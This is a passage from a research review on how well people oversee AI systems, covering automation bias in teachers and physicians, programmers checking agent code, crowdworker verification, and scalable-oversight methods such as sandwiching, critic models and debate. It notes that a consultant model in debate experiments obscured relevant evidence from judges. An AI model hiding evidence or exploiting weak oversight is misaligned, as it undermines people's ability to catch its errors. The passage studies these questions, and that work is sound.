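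Because the marks revealed the answer, the experiment measured willingness to override a grade, not the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be off by three points. In the harsh version, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points when the 5 supposedly came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it supposedly came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label made the error 22% larger. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

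The proposed grade therefore strongly influenced teachers regardless of who had supplied it, and the AI label added a smaller effect. In an experiment with physicians that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Much of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice from any source.

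The AI label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with a master's or doctoral degree, those who rated their technological skills highly and those who taught humanities. It had no clear effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology or science teachers. Goulas and colleagues warn that the margins of error overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age, so it is safer to conclude that education and technical confidence did not protect the teachers than that the people most comfortable with AI are its worst overseers.

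The paper attributes most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. However, it reports that teachers rated a human grader's ability higher than an AI's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

### Whether training protects people

Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all learned about AI's weaknesses in a 20-hour AI literacy course. The researchers randomly gave them either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six written cases. The physicians could decide whether to consult the model. Those who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately.

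The course did not make physicians immune to the planted errors, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it. Suppose the errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by 15 points. The course halved the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, but did nothing if they would also have lost 15. To find out, the researchers would have needed to give the same errors to physicians who had not taken the course, ideally after randomly assigning who took it.

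*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared people with different training. It surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who learn about AI as part of their education. It compared them with 702 people of similar age who had attended university, taken from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

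When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%. The real gap is probably wider, because only people who start with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, and cadets were right more often in practice rounds. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, about what guessing would give. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two.

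The cadets' training may explain this, but so could several other differences. The public answered in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released or widely known, and the cadets answered in 2025. The cadets were all at one selective American institution and received course credit for taking part. They were also much better at the task, and someone who can see the right answer needs advice less. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it can't adjust for unmeasured differences.

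Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was no reason to switch.

### Experts who reject correct advice

An overseer needs to accept an AI's correct advice as well as catch its errors. Imagine a physician who is right 75% of the time and ignores an AI that is right 92% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the physician has a high error-catch rate of 75%, but would diagnose more patients correctly by copying the AI. Training that only makes people suspicious could produce more reviewers like this, so experiments should also measure how often people reject correct advice.

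Experts do seem prone to this kind of underreliance. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, which reduced their accuracy. In a field study of three radiology departments, radiologists in two found weighing the AI's output so demanding that they stopped using it in their final judgements.

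The heart-sound experiment shows signs of the same problem. In the first block the AI got nine of ten recordings right, but participants averaged only about eight. They must have rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its single error. The same people later accepted many wrong answers, so one person can be both too trusting and too sceptical.

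A trial by Goh and colleagues is the best-known example of experts failing to benefit from a good system. They gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases and let half use GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have dismissed GPT-4's correct answers, asked it poor questions or stuck to their first ideas, but the trial did not test these explanations. If poor questions were the problem, better software or practice in using it might help. If physicians dismissed good answers, they would need to learn to recognise which answers deserve trust, the same skill they need for catching errors.

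In this trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, so their involvement lowered the score on these six cases. The usual argument for having a doctor review an AI's diagnosis assumes that the doctor will improve it. The test was narrow, because written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as examining patients and deciding what to ask them. But current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which makes it harder for a physician to improve on the answer and easier to make it worse.

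Giving experts less advice may reduce their underreliance on it. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised some participants on every decision and skipped some decisions at random for others. People who considered themselves financially knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes gave none, while other participants tended to accept less. The self-described experts also grew less receptive over time to an AI that always gave advice, even though the advice was sound. The researchers think that repeatedly reconciling someone else's view with your own is tiring. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt they were, so trained professionals may behave differently.

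### How artificial the experiments are

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a system a hospital would normally use. Its advice was wrong in 30% of the main mammogram cases in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in 47% of the cases in the eye-tracking study and in half the residents' cases. The absolute number of mistakes in these studies is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice.

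The catch rates in these experiments could be higher or lower than in practice. Because of the low-prevalence effect, professionals may do worse with a more reliable system than they did in the laboratory. But doctors may take more care with real patients than in an experiment, where their mistakes harmed nobody.

When researchers invent the AI's mistakes, they may choose ones that are unusually easy or hard to notice. The eye-tracking and pathology studies avoided this by using real AI models. Real models may fail on images that people also find difficult. But without AI, the screening readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, so the difficulty of the images can't explain why they found only 39% with AI.

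A large Swedish trial provides some evidence from real screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. They also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), wrongly flagged no larger a share of healthy women, and had a 44% lower reading workload. Any automation bias that occurred did not outweigh these benefits.

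Professionals can get better overall results with an AI system while catching fewer of its errors. Suppose that radiologists working alone find 75 of every 100 cancers. An AI system marks 85 of the 100, and the radiologists confirm 90% of those but find only six (40%) of the 15 it missed. They now find about 82 cancers in total. At the 75% rate they achieved alone, they would have found about 11 of the 15 that the AI missed.

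## Experiments with general users and programmers

Most people who check AI output are not radiologists or pilots, but they also differ widely in how many errors they catch. Researchers have studied whether skill at the task, trust in AI, intelligence and enjoyment of hard thinking explain these differences. In the largest experiments, people who distrusted AI more tended to catch more errors. Skill helps people work out what to test.

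### Programmers who checked the wrong things

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

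The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the rest it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked.
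- Behavioural oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as reading code or running tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, an error-catch rate of 39%. The table shows where the other attempts failed.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
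| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Some participants made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. Others thought about what could go wrong but produced no diagnostic evidence, which is a result that depends on whether the defect is present. In the billing task, testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and was not. A few participants got a revealing result like this but did not realise what it meant.

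People did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. A manager who audited only whether reviewers had done extra checks would have passed nearly all of those cases.

Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The seven advanced programmers were a fifth of the group and, at those rates, made 29% of the catches, so catches were somewhat concentrated among them. The size of the gap between skill levels is uncertain because there were only six beginners. Experience with AI agents did not predict success, which suggests that people do not learn to check work just by delegating a lot of it.

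The choice of defect mattered even more than skill. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling program, which wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. The overall catch rate of 39% is therefore weak evidence of how programmers would do with other errors.

### Distrust of AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers saw tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures but presented them as coming from an AI.

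A week earlier, 1,230 of these workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics caught more errors than the enthusiasts. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits such as age and sex.

Suspicious participants had an advantage in this experiment because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and rejects 30% of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 20%. With four in seven figures wrong, the sceptic is slightly more accurate (70% compared with 69%). With one in 20 wrong, the enthusiast is much more accurate (79% compared with 70%), though the sceptic still catches more errors. Hiring sceptics might therefore make sense for work in which a missed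 error does far more harm than a false alarm, but not for all work.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. They ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

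In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure probably overstates surrender. Many people would have reached the same tempting answer alone, and others may have thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

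Participants rated their trust in the chatbot after the puzzles, so catching its mistakes may have lowered their trust. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes beforehand, so their study is better evidence that scepticism comes before catching errors. It still doesn't prove that making people more sceptical would help them catch more, since sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

People who trust an AI may still intend to check it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed an AI's answers about short videos to 56 people at a technical university in Milan, mostly computing students. After each answer, participants rated their trust and said how they would use the AI for a similar task. In the 64 cases where they gave the highest trust rating, they chose to verify the output in 37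 and to delegate fully in 27. But these were stated intentions, and the experiments with programmers show how often people can miss an error when they do check.

### Thinking style and intelligence

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute intelligence test and a short questionnaire measuring need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. They pooled the cases from the three experiments in which people had consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test had 63% lower odds of following the wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had 54% lower odds.

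The intelligence result is hard to separate from skill at the task. People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to solve these puzzles without help, and someone who already knows the answer can easily reject a wrong one. The result may not apply to work that depends on specialist knowledge, such as checking a tax return.

Need for cognition may also affect who benefits from efforts to improve checking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing with 199 people who made decisions about food with AI advice. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did, whereas it brought physicians no measurable benefit in the heart-sound experiment. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People with a high need for cognition also benefited more, so a rule that makes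 everyone think first could raise the average catch rate and still widen the gap between strong and weak checkers.

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, tried to directly measure people's inclination to check AI. Over six studies with 1,341 people, they developed a 13-item questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use scale. It covers verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI works, and reflecting on the wider effects of using it. Scores rose with need for cognition but were not linked to performance on puzzles like those Shaw and Nave used. This suggests that the scale is more a measure of willingness to think than of ability to reason.

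In the final study, 191 adults judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Scale scores explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. By a rough calculation, someone with a scale score in the top half would have about a 58% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. This link is strong enough to be useful for research, but far too weak for choosing who should check an AI's work.

Even this link may partly reflect willingness to guess. Participants could answer "unsure", but that counted as wrong, so someone who guessed would on average outscore someone who admitted doubt. The scale predicted accuracy best when the chatbot gave no usable source. Lau and colleagues think people who scored high on the scale looked for evidence elsewhere, but some may just have been more willing to guess.

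### Judging one's own work

Someone who can't verify an AI's answer could still ask a colleague, but only if they realise they need help. The programmers often didn't realise they needed it. They failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that sent work to a senior colleague whenever confidence was 3 or lower would have caught at most nine of the 43 failures. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

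The chatbot in the first puzzle experiment had a similar effect. It was wrong about half the time, yet average confidence was 77% among people with access to it and 65% among those without.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied self-assessment more directly in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. The same pattern appeared in a second study with 452 people.

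On tests like this, the people who do worst usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. When people used AI, that link between low skill and overconfidence disappeared. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, because AI narrows the gap between weak and strong scores, so weak performers can't stand out as much. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

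The Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared here, meaning that overestimation was no longer mainly a problem of weak performers. Many workplaces let capable staff decide when to ask for a second opinion. If AI makes capable staff overconfident too, their decision not to ask becomes a less reliable sign that the work is sound. It would be safer to base that decision on something other than confidence, such as the stakes or whether anyone has tested the main requirements.

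Confidence is still somewhat informative. When Shaw and Nave asked about confidence on each puzzle separately, a rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right. Among the programmers, 16 caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Asking reviewers whether they checked a piece of work less carefully than usual might therefore reveal more than asking whether they are sure. But the programmers gave these ratings after finishing each task, and finding a defect could itself have made them feel thorough.

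### What effort and payment change

Offering workers a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in an experiment by Beck and colleagues. Half of the workers could earn £0.75, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win to make workers try harder, or they may already have been doing their best.

The kinds of error workers missed suggest that many lacked knowledge. They caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The rules were on the screen, but checking more carefully does little to help workers who don't understand them.

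Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this extra effort still led them to reject fewer figures than the other half. They accepted more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. The paper's abstract presents the requirement as harmful, which is fair only if missed errors matter more than false alarms. Beck and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by having one group flag errors and another correct them.

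In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 450 participants $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share who rejected its wrong answers rose from 20% to 42% with these incentives and feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

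| Puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |

Payment and feedback raised all three scores, including the one without the chatbot. A wrong chatbot lowered scores by about 12 points without payment and feedback, and by about 19 points with them. The larger drop could be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the damage shrank. People mainly seem to have become better at the puzzles. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback raised the scores, because participants received both or neither.

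Time limits, by contrast, made people less likely to correct wrong answers. In another of the experiments, participants with only 30 seconds per puzzle correctly overrode about 6% of the wrong answers they received, compared with a little under 20% for those without a limit.

All these participants had little at stake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. Professionals usually have more to lose, so the findings about effort are the least likely to apply to their work. The findings about knowledge seem more likely to apply, because people do not learn a reporting rule just by having more at stake. Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzles demonstrate the effect cleanly but do not show how people use AI elsewhere (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). For data labelling, however, crowdworkers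 are a realistic sample, because companies hire them to do this work.

### Learning from errors

Halfway through their session, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds (about 92% of cases), but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Everyone saw their results, so the improvement could equally be due to practice. The findings suggest that people can get better at checking within a single session by interpreting their checks better, without making more of them.

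A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs further testing.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors affect people's later willingness to use an AI. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

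That is a weak response, because someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing that well could explain why most bids were low. Those doubts explain less well why bids were only six cents lower after five errors than after one. Ten examples are limited evidence, though, so some reluctance to change one's mind is reasonable.

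Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complex ones, but found no significant difference. So users may not treat a failure on an easy task as a warning that the tool's abilities are uneven.

In the emissions experiment, by contrast, early errors had no clear effect. Workers who began with three wrong figures did about as well afterwards as those who began with three correct ones. Nobody told them which figures were wrong, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed people each failed diagram. This difference could explain the conflicting results, although the tasks differed in other ways too. If it does, people who overlook an AI's errors, and are never told about them, will not get the experience that might have taught them to check more carefully.

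## Experiments that give the overseer AI help

Many of the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures missed errors because they did not understand the reporting rules. An AI assistant could have explained the rules. Researchers in scalable oversight hope that AI help will even let ordinary people judge work that only experts can judge today, and perhaps work that nobody could judge alone. If it does, a shortage of expert checkers will matter far less. But the assistant can be wrong too, and it may make the same mistakes as the system under review.

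### Sandwiching

Researchers can test this hope only on tasks where someone knows the right answers. In an approach called sandwiching, they pick a task on which an AI model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers score their answers against the experts'. The experts take no part before the scoring, because the aim is to imitate a future in which no expert can check the answers.

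Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and a year later Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either unaided people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if they had more than one exchange with the model. Many of the successful participants may have simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

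That rule can work well. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20% of all the questions, including some the model gets wrong. If the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't, a person who copies the model on the rest scores 80%. They beat the model without finding a flaw in its reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

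Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The model's own answer was wrong on one of the four. Talking to a chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying the model every time would have given them 75%. On the questions the model got wrong, people answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people did some checking, either by drawing contradictory statements out of the chatbot or by piecing the answer together from several replies.

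### Critics and debate

An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output, which gives the person something specific to check. OpenAI's CriticGPT, the best-known early example, found more flaws than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

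In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge who always believed a real AI system would score higher, because real systems are usually right.

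Early results with human judges were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A year later, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

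People's existing beliefs do not seem to prevent debate from working. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and judges with mainstream views gained as much as sceptics.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest human experiments, five in all, with 507 people judging questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 41.3% right to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

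The gain from debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, and some could have improved just by becoming unsure. The number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, and 53 is not clearly better than guessing. Another group offers some further support. Reading debates raised its members' accuracy from 52% to 63%, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debates afterwards did not raise their accuracy further.

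Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. When they were at least 85% confident after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but they were that confident in only 28% of judgements.

### What suggested answers do to error-catching

An AI assistant can also help in a simpler way, by suggesting answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which a model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained mostly by adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it got wrong.

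*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It covers 3,957 items, many of them close to real oversight work, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people rated each item without help, and three others rated it with each of two forms of help. In total, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements. The study took the most common answer in each group of three as the group's answer.

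In one form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in them, so that raters would not just pick the one with the highest confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the other questions to the rater.

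The table shows what happened with suggested answers, scaled to 1,000 items.

| | Committee without help | Committee with suggested answers |
|---|---|---|
| 347 items Sonnet got wrong: committee right | 127 | 71 |
| 653 items Sonnet got right: committee right | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 items: committee right | 625 | 617 |

With AI help, committees corrected 56 fewer of Sonnet's errors but got 48 more of the other items right, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%. The share of Sonnet's errors they corrected fell from 37% to 21%. Splitting the question into parts raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors that committees corrected still fell from 36% to 22%.

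Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one of these items, a chatbot told a user that their demographic was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumed that the user was male. It then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Two of the three raters who saw suggestions chose the wrong verdict, although the suggestions included both.

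Splitting questions into parts was meant to give raters the parts the model had low confidence in. But on questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons between conditions do not show how much difference the help itself made. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that raters were randomly assigned. All the unaided judgements about household robots came from only 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could have shifted that comparison.

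The assistants also had no web search, while the versions of the models used for scoring could search the web for some factual questions. Accuracy fell by 26 points with suggested answers on one set of 300 fact-finding questions. Without that set, suggestions would have raised overall accuracy by about one point. But the set contains only about 56 of Sonnet's errors, too few to explain why committees with suggestions caught about 220 fewer errors across the study.

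### Choosing between the person and the model

Unaided committees and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%, but they were often right on different items. Someone who could always tell which was right would score 78.0%, which is the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right plus the 12.7% that only the committees got right.

In practice, any rule for choosing between the committee and Sonnet has to work without the correct answer. Of the 1,000 items, the committee alone was right on 127 and Sonnet alone on 155. Always trusting Sonnet would therefore be right in 55% of these 282 cases. A rule would have to be right in about 73% of them to raise overall accuracy five points above Sonnet's.

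Shi and colleagues tested several rules for combining answers from people and a model in 260 set-ups. One rule took the more confident source's answer, another turned to people when the model's confidence was low, and a third used both confidence scores to predict who would be right. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Some combinations gained a little. For example, choosing the more confident of Sonnet and the unaided committee raised accuracy on the test items from 67.0% to 67.9%.

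The rules failed mainly because confidence was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence carried no information. Agreement among the human raters was even less informative, at 64%.

Such rules have particular trouble with confident errors. On 39 unsafe instructions to household robots, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers sampled it, while the committee was right. The rule that trusted the more confident source kept Sonnet's answer in all 39 cases.

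### Showing evidence without a verdict

Routing the AI's least confident judgments to people worked better in a study by Jain and colleagues, in which people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of the sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result slightly.

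They then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The most useful version showed search results and quoted passages but left out the AI's reasoning and verdict. On uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On those it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining these people's majority verdicts with the AI's confident ones brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

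Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when they followed wrong instructions that their gauges and map contradicted.

Evidence from an AI may help the overseer even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right passage and misread it. The evidence should help less when the search turns up misleading sources. There also has to be something to quote, and there often is for a factual claim but less often for a business strategy.

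Jain and colleagues also tried a version of debate, showing people two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help people when the AI was right or hurt them when the AI was wrong, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored it.

### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

People can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues asked people online to classify statements as true or false and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had followed it. They underweighted its predictions mostly because they overrated their own judgement rather than because they distrusted the AI.

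For example, suppose an AI puts the chance that a statement is true at 90%, but a person whose impressions are right 65% of the time thinks it is false. If their mistakes are unrelated, the statement is still 83% likely to be true. But if the person believes their impressions are right 95% of the time, they will put the chance at only 32% and overrule the AI.

People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues attribute at least 7.7% of people's wrong classifications to mistakes in combining the AI's estimate with their own view. Showing people the AI's estimate had almost no benefit on statements where the AI was uncertain. Most of the benefit came from dividing the statements between the AI and people.

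This result is compatible with the study by Shi and colleagues, in which raters adopted the model's errors. Someone who only partly defers to an AI will adopt some of its errors and still reject many of its correct answers. In that study, committees with suggested answers still got about 16% of the items wrong when Sonnet was right.

### Whether help narrows the gap between people

Few of these studies show who benefits from help. Shi and colleagues do not report results by raters' skill. Xu and colleagues tested only lay raters and warn that experts could produce very different results. Recchia and colleagues found that people with better numeracy scores were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), but that correlation is with their accuracy when using the chatbot, not with how much the chatbot helped them.

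In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students test a shopping chatbot for harmful or misleading answers, once with AI help and once without. The AI suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. With help, the average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse and 35 found no failures either way.

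AI help apparently let more students find failures. The students recorded only 11 successful attempts without AI, so at most 11 of them had found a failure. At least 30 found one with AI, although about half the students still found none.

However, more than half of the students who found a failure without help did worse with AI. Six students did worse, and all of them must have found a failure without help, which at most 11 students had done. Regression to the mean could explain much of this, because success was rare.

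The students themselves also decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and the AI may have influenced those decisions. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and students recorded the same type of failure in 96% of those. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. Some of the extra failures may therefore be ordinary answers that the AI labelled as failures. An expert could settle this by reviewing the conversations without knowing which students had help.

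Raters also seem to benefit less from AI help as they gain practice. In a later round that Jain and colleagues ran with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence from the AI no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

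This suggests that evidence can narrow the gap between beginners and skilled people by helping beginners, while a visible verdict could narrow it by making skilled people worse. However, the comparison is between rounds, not between stronger and weaker raters in the same round. A better test would measure what share of errors each person catches without help, then randomly assign the type of help.

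### Whether AI can replace human checkers

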